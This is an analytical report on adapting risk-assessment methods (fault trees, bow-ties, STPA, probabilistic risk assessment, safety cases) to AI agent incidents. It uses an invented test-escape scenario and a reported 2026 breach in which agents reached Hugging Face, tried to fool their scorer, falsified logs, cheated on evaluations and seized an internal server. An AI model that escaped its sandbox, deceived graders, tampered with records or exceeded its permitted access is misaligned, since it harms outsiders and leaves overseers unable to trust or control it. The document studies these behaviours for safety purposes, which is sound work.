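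In 2026, test environments with an unintended route to the internet and tasks that agents couldn't complete both appeared at more than one organisation. These patterns are worth taking seriously even though nobody can calculate how often they occur. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework that would make such comparisons more systematic. It traces an agent's failure through how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's errors in understanding or reasoning, and it specifies the logs an investigator needs for each. If several developers used it, a recurring cause would be easier to recognise even when the incidents looked different.

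Ranking the causes by frequency is riskier, because the most common cause in the reports may only be the easiest to notice. People notice when an agent crashes a server, but an incident in which an agent reads a file it shouldn't may never appear in the pool.

A developer can learn more by comparing rates within its own records. Suppose it finds 30 near misses in 10,000 impossible tasks and 10 in 100,000 ordinary ones, again with invented numbers. The rates are 0.3% and 0.01%, so impossible tasks look 30 times as dangerous. If the developer detects only a fifth of its near misses, both true rates are five times higher, but the ratio is still 30. This holds as long as detection is equally good for both kinds of task. The developer also needs a count of the impossible tasks that ended uneventfully.

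Safeguards are easier to study than accidents because they are tested much more often than accidents happen. If agents at five developers made 200 recorded attempts to get past a certain kind of gateway and 6 succeeded, the gateway failed in 3% of recorded attempts. The gateway's logs may already contain the number of attempts. The true failure rate could be higher, since an agent that gets through may leave no record, and 200 attempts by copies of one model provide less evidence than 200 by different models. But an engineer choosing between two gateways can still use a rough figure, without waiting for a serious accident to get it.

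## Which risk assessment methods from other industries can be adapted?

An engineer who knows that a gateway fails in 3% of recorded attempts still doesn't know what else could let an agent out, or what would happen afterwards. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers have faced similar questions for decades and developed several methods for answering them.

Analysts use these methods to trace how a hazard could lead to harm and to estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) calls these steps scenario building and risk estimation, and recommends doing them together. But risk estimation needs much more evidence, including a measure of exposure. For AI agents, the methods are currently much better at finding hazards than at estimating their likelihood and severity.

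| Method | What the analyst does | Incident evidence it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Lists how each part could fail and what would follow | Which parts failed, how often, and whether anyone noticed | A ranked list of failures |
| Fault tree | Works backwards from a bad event to the failures that could cause it | Causes of past events, and failure rates | Combinations of causes, with a probability if the rates are known |
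| Event tree | Works forwards from a first event through each safeguard | Whether each safeguard held | Possible outcomes and their probabilities |
| Bow-tie diagram | Sets out causes and consequences on either side of one event, with barriers in between | Which barriers held, failed or were missing | A picture of the barriers and the gaps |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Maps who controls what, and asks how each command could be unsafe | What people and software did, and what they had been told | Safety requirements |
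| Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) | Combines scenarios with likelihoods and severities | All of the above, plus exposure | A risk estimate with a range |
| Safety case | Argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Events that support or contradict a claim | An argument that a reviewer can accept or reject |

### Failure modes and fault trees

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and list the ways each part could fail. For example, a test network's gateway could let traffic through because someone entered a wrong rule, or it could crash and block all traffic. In a common version of the method, engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. The wrong rule might get 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 and the crash 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so the team would deal with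 the wrong rule first. These products rank the failures but are not probabilities. Pooled reports would make the list more complete, because a developer could add failures that had so far happened only to others.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) relies on engineers being able to list the possible failures in advance. This is reasonable for a pump, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI model might misbehave. Engineers using FMEA also consider parts one at a time, so they can miss dangers that arise from interactions between parts that are each working correctly.

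Partly for such reasons, Koessler and Schuett (2023) left FMEA out of their early review, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They found more than 100 techniques, mostly in a leading international standard and in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten, including bow-ties and STPA, but warned that these would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks. They reviewed the literature and made suggestions for AI companies, but did not test the techniques on a real system.

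Some of Koessler and Schuett's exclusions now look out of date. They set aside methods for preventing human error in routine work because no routine task at an AI company then seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They said developers should reconsider if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system. OpenAI's on-call staff were in roughly that position on 27 June 2026, when they advised that there was no need to stop the agents. Methods that estimate how often a tired operator misreads an alarm are therefore worth reconsidering.

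*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a way to look for unknown failures. Assessors start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, rather than from its parts. For example, an agent that can find software flaws and has access to a shared server might exploit the server, even if no agent has done so before. The framework is available as a workbook that developers, evaluators and regulators can use. To learn whether it finds hazards reliably, someone would have to give the same system to several teams and compare the hazards they list.

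A fault tree starts from a single bad event, such as the gateway letting an agent's traffic out. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a wrong rule is in place when an agent tries to leave, and a 1% chance that the agent finds and exploits a flaw in the gateway. Either would let the agent out, so the analyst joins them with an "or". If they are independent, the chance that the agent gets out is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. If the agent had to defeat two separate gateways, the analyst would join the two failures with an "and" and multiply their probabilities.

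A minimal cut set is a set of failures that is just enough to cause the event. In this tree, the wrong rule and the exploited flaw are each a minimal cut set, so either one alone can let an agent out. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessments with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A regulator could similarly require that no single failure lets an agent reach an outside system, and ask for a fault tree as evidence. This may be the best current use of fault trees for AI, because it doesn't require failure rates, which nobody has.

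Fault trees, which show what could go wrong, can also help explain an incident afterwards. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a formal theory of causation to them. A precise definition of cause would be useful if, for example, the gateway's rule was wrong and the agent had also exploited a flaw. But the work is mathematical, and an investigator who left the true cause out of the tree would still get the wrong answer.

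Koessler and Schuett consider fault and event trees too simple to use alone for catastrophic AI risks, because they reduce causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains. This criticism seems fair for a slow loss of oversight across a company, which may have no clear starting point. The simplification is less of a problem for an agent that leaves a test network, because leaving is a yes-or-no event.

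### A bow-tie for an agent that leaves its test

A bow-tie diagram places an unwanted event in the middle. The left side shows its causes and the barriers that should prevent it, and the right side shows the barriers that should limit the harm, followed by the consequences. For example, a developer might test an agent on a security exercise that an outside company supplies and runs in what is meant to be a closed network. The event in the middle would be the agent reaching an outside system.

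| Causes | Preventive barriers | Event | Mitigating barriers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester leaves a route to the internet open | Someone tries to reach an outside address before the test | **The agent reaches an outside system** | An alert, and staff who can stop the agent | The agent reads or changes other people's data |
| A gateway rule is wrong | A second person checks the rules | | The outside system's login check | An outside service slows down or fails |
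| The agent exploits a flaw in shared software | Prompt repairs, and few shared services | | A quick warning to the system's owner | Agents use stolen credentials to break in elsewhere |
| An impossible task leads the agent to look for other ways to finish | A check that every task can be completed | | | |

Under the American agencies' definition, near misses all stop on the left of this diagram, while under the OECD's they can also stop on the right. A record of which barriers held would let an analyst apply either definition.

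A bow-tie is quick to draw. Koessler and Schuett recommend it as a starting point but warn that it often only organises what people already know. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) takes advantage of this in its interviews, where developers of products with AI agents put a risk they had tried to reduce in the middle of a bow-tie, then added its causes, consequences and controls. The interviewer also asked what trade-offs each preventive control had required, which is useful information that incident forms seldom collect.

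To find causes that nobody has thought of, analysts can combine the bow-tie with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they apply words such as "no" and "reverse" to each function and ask what would happen. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) does this for a dam whose operators lose control of the spillway gates. "No status reported to the operator" and a reversed gate command become causes on the left of the bow-tie. For the AI test, applying "no" to the alert would prompt the developer to ask what happens if staff never receive it. But HAZOP relies on each step having a clear intended result, so it suits a spillway gate better than an agent that can choose its own method.

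A bow-tie assumes that its barriers are independent, and this is the assumption that fits AI least well. Unlike a flood, an agent may look for the weakest barrier by trying one after another, and agents that communicate can tell one another which barrier failed. A detailed bow-tie also shows where a developer's defences are weak, so the full version should not go into a public database.

### The same event as a tree of probabilities

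An event tree puts the barriers in order and gives each a probability of failure. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tree starts when an agent tries to leave the test network. The gateway lets 3% of attempts through, based on the fault tree. Staff fail to stop an escaped agent in time in 20% of cases, based on the developer's drills. The outside system's login check fails in 10% of cases.

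| Outcome | Calculation | Expected number in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks the agent | 0.97 | 970 |
| The agent gets out, and staff stop it in time | 0.03 × 0.8 | 24 |
| Staff are too late, and the login check holds | 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Staff are too late, and the agent breaks in | 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.6 |

The developer would expect six break-ins in 10,000 attempts. The tree also shows that halving any one of the three failure rates would halve the number of break-ins, so the developer could work on whichever rate is easiest to halve.

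This multiplication is correct only if each figure still holds after the earlier safeguards have failed. The 20% comes from drills, in which staff may have known that an agent was supposed to escape. An analyst could complete the tree without asking whether staff would respond the same way to an escape they didn't expect.

### What STPA finds that the tree misses

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

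1. Name the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what each command controls, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be unsafe to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
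4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe command.

In the invented test, the loss is damage to somebody else's system, and the hazard is an agent under test with access to the internet. The developer's staff and the tester can both stop the agent, and both receive alerts about its traffic. The third stage gives at least four ways in which the command "stop the agent" could go wrong:

| Problem with the command | Example |
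|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff see traffic to a company's website but think the website is part of the exercise |
| Giving it causes harm | Staff shut everything down and erase the logs that the website's owner needs |
| It comes too late | Staff wait for a manager's approval while the agent continues |
| It ends too soon | Staff restart the test before they have found every way out |

The last of these resembles what happened at OpenAI, which resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026 and had agents on the internet again the next day.

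In the fourth stage, analysts ask why staff would think that a real website was part of the exercise. Suppose the developer believes the tester has cut the network off from the internet, while the tester believes the developer's gateway does so. Nobody has checked the gateway's rules, because both companies think another barrier makes them unimportant. When an alert shows the agent logging in to a company's website, staff at both assume the website is a simulation because they are sure the test is offline. Every machine is working as configured, and everyone is acting sensibly given what they believe.

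The event tree contained a gateway and a staff response but no connection between them. Suppose this false belief explains every wrong rule. Of the 30 agents that get past the gateway in 1,000 attempts, 20 get past because of a wrong rule, and staff ignore the alert in all 20 cases. Staff respond too late to 2 of the other 10. So 22 agents get past both safeguards instead of 6, and the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.6 to 2.2 in 1,000 attempts. The gateway still fails 3% of the time and staff perform just as well in drills, so nobody would find the problem by checking each safeguard's record separately.

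An analyst can add the false belief to the event tree once someone has identified it, and a good nuclear analyst would look for shared causes anyway. But the event tree relied on the analyst to think of the belief, whereas STPA includes a step for identifying what each controller believes. STPA also leads to a requirement that a named person try to reach an outside address from inside the network before each test, and that staff treat outgoing traffic as real until they have shown otherwise.

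Pooled reports could also reveal such dependence if they recorded the state of every safeguard in every event. An analyst who saw that staff responded too late in 22 of 30 cases, rather than the 6 expected from drills, would know that something connected the two failures. Nobody could see this if the figures for each safeguard were on separate forms.

### Do systems methods work on AI developers?

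Some evidence for STPA comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that finding the same defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging and took fairly little staff time, but Google was judging its own pilot in hindsight, and the pilot concerned the reliability of its services. Koessler and Schuett also note a dispute over whether STPA finds more causes than older methods or only different ones.

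Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of an AI safety case and identified causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so gaps were easy to find. It would be a much better test to run the trial he recommends, in which a developer assigns one or two people to use STPA, compares the hazards they find with those from its existing process, and records the cost.

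The most thorough attempt in 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues), applies STPA and two related methods to a whole company. It reconstructs a typical frontier developer from public documents and analyzes how that developer could lose control of an AI agent that writes its code.

One of these methods is used to find gaps in a written plan. It produced about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents named someone who could expand an AI model's use inside the company, but nobody who could restrict it and nobody responsible for incident reporting. Carlucci and colleagues add that companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly.

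STPA showed how an order to shut down an agent could arrive too late even if everyone did their job, because an alert waited in a queue or a procedure required approval. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for harm that builds up from ordinary work. It produced four patterns:

- several safeguards weaken together, as staff respond to the same pressure to work faster;
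- a new model replaces an old one overnight, but the monitoring is still designed for the old one;
- the agent's own code gradually becomes the standard by which staff judge its later code;
- a reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and so checks the code less independently.

None of these would appear in a test of the model alone. The pattern of safeguards weakening together is another reason to doubt that barriers are independent.

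But these are hypotheses about a composite company. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them happens in practice, and they say that other analysts could reasonably produce a different list. They also declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on frequency or consequences. Pooled incident records could supply some of that data.

Some of the evidence would have to come from routine operations. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers report how long they take to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer must handle, and how many exceptions to the access rules have accumulated. Developers would give the full figures to an auditor in confidence and publish only aggregated or redacted ones. These figures could show that safeguards were weakening before an agent got past them.

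Even systems methods work less well when the thing being controlled can adapt. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, a table of causes of loss of control. One of them is an AI system that has its own goals and obeys a shutdown order only when the order doesn't interfere with them. An analyst who uses the table will consider this possibility, but a developer would need to test the model itself to find out how likely it is.

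After an incident, investigators can use a related method called CAST (Causality Analysis based on Systems Theory). It uses the same kind of control diagram as STPA, so a developer that had already done STPA could start quickly. Mylius lists CAST studies of the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach largely left out the question of why OpenAI had not stopped the agents, which CAST would have been well suited to answer. A CAST investigator would ask what the on-call staff had been told on 27 June, what they believed the agents were doing, and why that seemed reasonable.

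### Putting numbers on rare harms

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) sets out what could happen, how likely each scenario is, and how bad it would be. The NRC judges near misses using PRA reactor models, which combine fault trees with event trees. Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation requirements that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below one in a billion per flight hour.

The method normally relies on parts with fairly stable failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues note that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but can't divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. In the invented test, the 3% applies to one model against one gateway. A more capable model might get through the same, unchanged gateway 30% of the time.

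Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and for a written record of the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card. Broad bands show the uncertainty better than a precise figure would, but they can grow very wide when an analyst multiplies them. Suppose each of the three probabilities in the event tree could be three times too high or too low. If all three were off by that much in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). The chance of a break-in per attempt could then be anywhere from about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 62.

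Errors often partly cancel out. If the three estimates are independent and each has a 95% range of a factor of three either way, the 95% range for the result is a factor of about seven either way, assuming the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. But one false belief can affect several estimates at once, as in the offline test, and then that range is too narrow. Touzet and colleagues recommend tools that represent such connections, including Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends on what else has happened. They complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence.

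SaferAI has applied quantitative risk modelling to cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. According to Carlucci and colleagues, one of whom works at SaferAI, the analysts divide an attack into steps, assign each a probability, and combine these into an overall estimate. They can do this because MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, provides a standard list of steps, and decades of attack data provide a basis for the probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the approach does not work for loss of control because no accepted list of steps exists, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are too immature to supply probabilities.

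This argument dates from June 2026, and later incidents weaken part of it. The Hugging Face breach provides one real sequence of events. With several more cases like it, analysts could compile a decent first list of the steps in break-ins during tests. Those cases would help much less with estimating the risk of catastrophes, because any estimate would have to extend well beyond the worst event on record.

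This restricts how a regulator could use the numbers. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. If the limit were one break-in per 1,000 attempts, the regulator could not tell from a range of 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 62 whether the developer had met it. For now, the regulator could do more with firm rules, such as the ban on single points of failure, and could use the model to decide where better data would matter most. In the invented test, the most valuable data would be on how staff respond to an unexpected alert.

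### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the invented test, the main claim might be that the agent can't harm outsiders. Three further claims might support it: the gateway blocks the agent, staff will stop it if it gets out, and it has no credentials for any outside system. A reviewer can challenge the argument, which need not contain any numbers.

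Pooled incidents are useful for safety cases because a single incident can refute a claim. OpenAI's agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, so developers should no longer argue that an agent is harmless because nobody gave it a password. Likewise, a report of one agent tampering with its logs weakens every safety case that relies on agents' logs being accurate.

Wisakanto and colleagues identify two weaknesses. A developer that wants a convincing argument may define the system's use so narrowly that it leaves out the most dangerous conditions, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. The claim that a test is offline has both weaknesses, since it puts the entire internet out of scope and supports much of the argument. Developers also need to reexamine the argument for each new model.

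The proposed remedy is to build safety cases on a systematic search for hazards. Touzet and colleagues stress that a safety case isn't meant to map every path to harm and so can't replace a risk model. Mylius would use STPA to check whether the safety case's argument has left anything out. His demonstration is some evidence that this works in principle. A more demanding test would be to apply STPA to a developer's real safety case and then check whether later incidents came from hazards it had found.

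Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, has suggested that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that provide high assurance, because adequate security and protection against scheming models are so hard to achieve. Mylius replies that using STPA to find hazards would still improve a weaker assessment. This seems right, because a developer that runs a test despite a gap in its safety argument should at least know about the gap and tell the people whose systems could be affected.

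### Can language models do the analysis?

These methods take a lot of skilled work, and a pool could contain thousands of reports. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model suggest ways commands could become unsafe, and a separate copy sort the suggestions into types. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they treat the results as a list of candidates.

*Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents*, a four-week course project by Mylius in 2024, proposed and demonstrated a way to have a language model infer possible causes from incident reports, so that an analyst could add up causes across many incidents. The project's summary gives no measure of accuracy. Inferring causes is difficult even for a person, because most public reports come from outsiders who never saw the logs. A model may supply a plausible cause that the report doesn't support, and totals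 that included many such causes would reflect the model's assumptions more than the incidents.

Classifying reports is easier than explaining them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a later tool that sorted the whole AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. A pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared language models' classifications with a human consensus on ten reports covering all seven of MIT's risk domains. This is a sensible way to look for obvious problems, but even if the models had agreed with the humans on all ten reports, their true rate of disagreement could still be about a quarter.

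An AI tool that analyses safety can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report sent out before its errors are resolved, and a tampered description that influences the analysis.

Tampering is a particular concern for a pool of agent incidents. OpenAI's agents mistakenly thought that an automated judge would read their transcripts, but this will become true for later agents if developers start using language models to read transcripts for a pool. The models should therefore work from records that the agents could not edit, and people should check a random sample of the models' conclusions, including cases in which the model found nothing wrong.

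## Why do people who see the same evidence judge the risk differently?

OpenAI's staff and Ajeya Cotra of METR read many of the same transcripts of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as misbehaviour "in an outlier scenario". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, compares the breach with the cheating known six months earlier and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A better pool of reports might not resolve this disagreement, because people disagree about risk for at least five reasons, and more evidence helps with some much more than others.

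| Why people disagree | Case | What more shared evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| They have different facts | What the agents wanted from Hugging Face | Usually a lot |
| They use different definitions or scoring rules | How capable GPT-5.6 Sol is, and what "High" risk means | Little, though it can show where the gap comes from |
| They explain the cause differently | Whether the breach was an accident of circumstances or a learned habit | A lot, if it includes experiments |
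| They started with different expectations | Whether a clean record is reassuring | Something, if the evidence would look different depending on who was right |
| They accept different amounts of risk | How unlikely a danger must be before a developer rules it out | Almost nothing |

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on a computing service they had used, but it did not have their written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* quotes a passage in which the company inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. Cotra assumed the same before she saw OpenAI's records.

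The transcripts changed her mind. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task in the test. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got it, so they wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. When it had to pick each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%.

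The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. Still, agents that can already produce every answer have little reason to steal an answer key. Hugging Face's inference was sensible given its logs, but it was probably wrong about the main motive. The motive affects the risk, because an agent that studies how to deceive its overseers is more worrying than one that copies answers.

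The two August reports also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But agents had altered entries in some of the transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues. Both statements could be true if the monitors read different records from those transcripts, and someone with access to both could check this quickly.

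### One test, three estimates

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

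| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even if everyone agrees on what the model did in each run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is nearly seven working weeks.

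Someone who wants to give the model honest work should count cheating as failure. That rule is less suitable for someone worried about an agent that will use any available means to get what it wants, because it treats a successful trick as a lack of ability. But counting every trick as a success can overstate ability, since finding a hidden answer may take much less skill than doing the task. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the range is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

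More runs would narrow the ranges but would not reduce the gap between 11.3 and 270. A test with fewer faults might, because it would leave less cheating to argue about. Until then, a pool should store the results under every rule, as METR did, along with the prompts, which METR believes can change how often a model cheats.

### "High" and "CB-2"

Developers' risk levels are also hard to compare. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic relevant background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. The next level, "Critical", applies if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of creating a threat without human intervention.

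Anthropic calls its upper level CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

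OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower levels are similar, but only OpenAI's compares the model with the tools of 2021. The upper levels differ more. A model that sped up experts without enabling them to do anything new would matter for Anthropic's assessment but might not be "Critical" at OpenAI.

The labels could easily mislead a regulator who compared them, because "High" sounds worse than "has not reached CB-2", yet the same model could receive both ratings. More test results would let someone apply both companies' definitions to one model, though they wouldn't make the labels equivalent. The outside review recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and conduct independent risk assessments. That work would be a good opportunity to try applying both definitions.

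### An outlier or a habit?

METR and Redwood's joint explanation of the Hugging Face breach overlaps with OpenAI's in giving a large role to impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI adds two causes, the models' persistence over long periods and the messages that drew them away from their goals. It calls the combination "rare and unexpected", but its own review of the models' training casts some doubt on that description. Cheating had increased during training, and OpenAI's automated grading had rewarded some of it. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for tools they weren't supposed to use. The rate of unauthorised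 communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the serious cases rose sharply.

This looks more like a habit the model had already learned, and the impossible tasks and the message board created an unusually good opportunity for it. The tendency probably wasn't rare, though that combination of circumstances may have been. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

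Wijk and colleagues explain the agents' conduct mainly by their aims during the test, which were to fool the scorer and to help one another, sometimes by risking their own tasks. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out how training had produced these tendencies, so the two reports partly address different questions.

In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs*, published by Redwood Research in November, Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt argue that models including Sol appear to cheat because it increases their score. This explanation is simpler and more general than OpenAI's list of causes, but it has to cover other agents' scores as well, because a model that sought only to raise its own score would not have risked failing its task to help others.

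Some outsiders blamed the instructions. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren’t just* quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as saying that the model "was doing what it was asked". The transcripts are strong evidence against this. The instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Stamos's view is easier to defend if "asked" includes everything that training had rewarded.

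The right repair depends on the explanation. If the breach was an outlier, OpenAI could remove impossible tasks and close the channels between agents. If it came from a habit, those repairs would help only until agents met another obstacle. OpenAI has evidence that circumstances matter a lot. In preliminary experiments on the same test, the instructions and software it uses for customers cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. This doesn't show that the habit has gone, because a model may behave well under one set of instructions and badly under another.

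A researcher could tell the explanations apart by running the same model repeatedly and removing one suspected cause at a time. The outside investigators had no access to the main model, and OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and restricted it from research. Controlled access to that model would therefore help more than additional transcripts of the same event.

### When a clean record is bad news

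METR's assessment of Sol also depended on what it expected beforehand. METR had no robust measurement, so it relied on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Someone who expects capabilities to jump would find the trend less reassuring.

METR also took it as a good sign that OpenAI had detected Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR about it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide it, while many people would see the same record as progress.

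Suppose a new model has a clean record, and two readers agree that it either behaves well or hides its misbehaviour. One puts the chance of hiding at 10%, the other at 50%. If a model that hides its misbehaviour always looks clean, the record gives them no reason to change their minds. Now suppose a tester plants hidden misbehaviour in the logs and finds that the monitors catch 90% of it. A model that hides would then look clean only one time in ten. If h is the reader's original probability of hiding, Bayes' rule gives:

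probability of hiding after a clean record = 0.1h ÷ (0.1h + 1 − h)

The readers' estimates fall to about 1% and 9%, which narrows the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 8. The test justifies this change only if planted misbehaviour is about as hard to detect as real misbehaviour. Shared evidence can therefore reduce a disagreement over expectations, but only if the evidence would look different depending on who was right. A thousand more clean records would not have brought these readers closer together before the monitors were tested.

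METR published its evaluation on 26 June, the same day that agents took over OpenAI's internal software server. OpenAI didn't discover the takeover until 5 July. The episode suggests that METR had too much confidence in OpenAI's ability to notice trouble, though it doesn't refute METR's argument, which was about more extreme tendencies such as systematic power-seeking.

Cotra was alarmed partly because her expectations had been so wrong. She had not expected so many agents, so much communication between them, their interest in the scorer, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks, or their efforts to falsify logs. Her co-investigator Ryan Greenblatt seems to have been less surprised, judging by the title of an April post listed in *The OpenAI HuggingFace incident*, "Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me". Misaligned means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Surprise reflects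 how far someone's opinion moved, so it is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

Her forecast also depends on an assumption about how fast AI will improve, which the transcripts cannot establish. She expects "extremely rapid advances in capabilities" and thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A reader who accepted every finding about July but expected slower progress could reasonably be much less worried. One commenter on her essay doubted that most of the possible routes to a takeover would be available within six months.

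### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

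METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that this survey answer could mean anything from 0% to 50%, and recommends an option such as "below 1%". This comes close to a dispute about acceptable risk, though neither organisation presents it that way. The survey could satisfy someone who would take further precautions only if the danger were more likely than not, but it would be useless to someone who would take them at 2%.

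METR graded Anthropic's reasoning, its presentation of the evidence and its conclusions separately. It agreed that the risk was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic had shown this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still set its direction. A pool that recorded only that both organisations had rated the risk "very low" would leave all of this out.

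Access to private material mattered too. Anthropic followed up with five employees who had at first given answers other than "unlikely", and four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) learned of this from correspondence, criticised it in its original review, and expected Anthropic to correct it. Two months earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had found the evidence in a different Anthropic report generally clear, so the miscount needn't reflect a habit of misreporting.

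Sharing records can reveal counting errors, but it can't settle how much risk people should accept. Suppose two officials agree that a test has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, and that cancelling it would cost $20 million. One official calculates an expected harm of $10 million and lets the test proceed. Her colleague gives five times as much weight to harm suffered by people who never agreed to the risk, so he counts the expected harm as $50 million and would cancel. She would cancel only if the chance of harm were above 2%, while he would cancel if it were above 0.4%.

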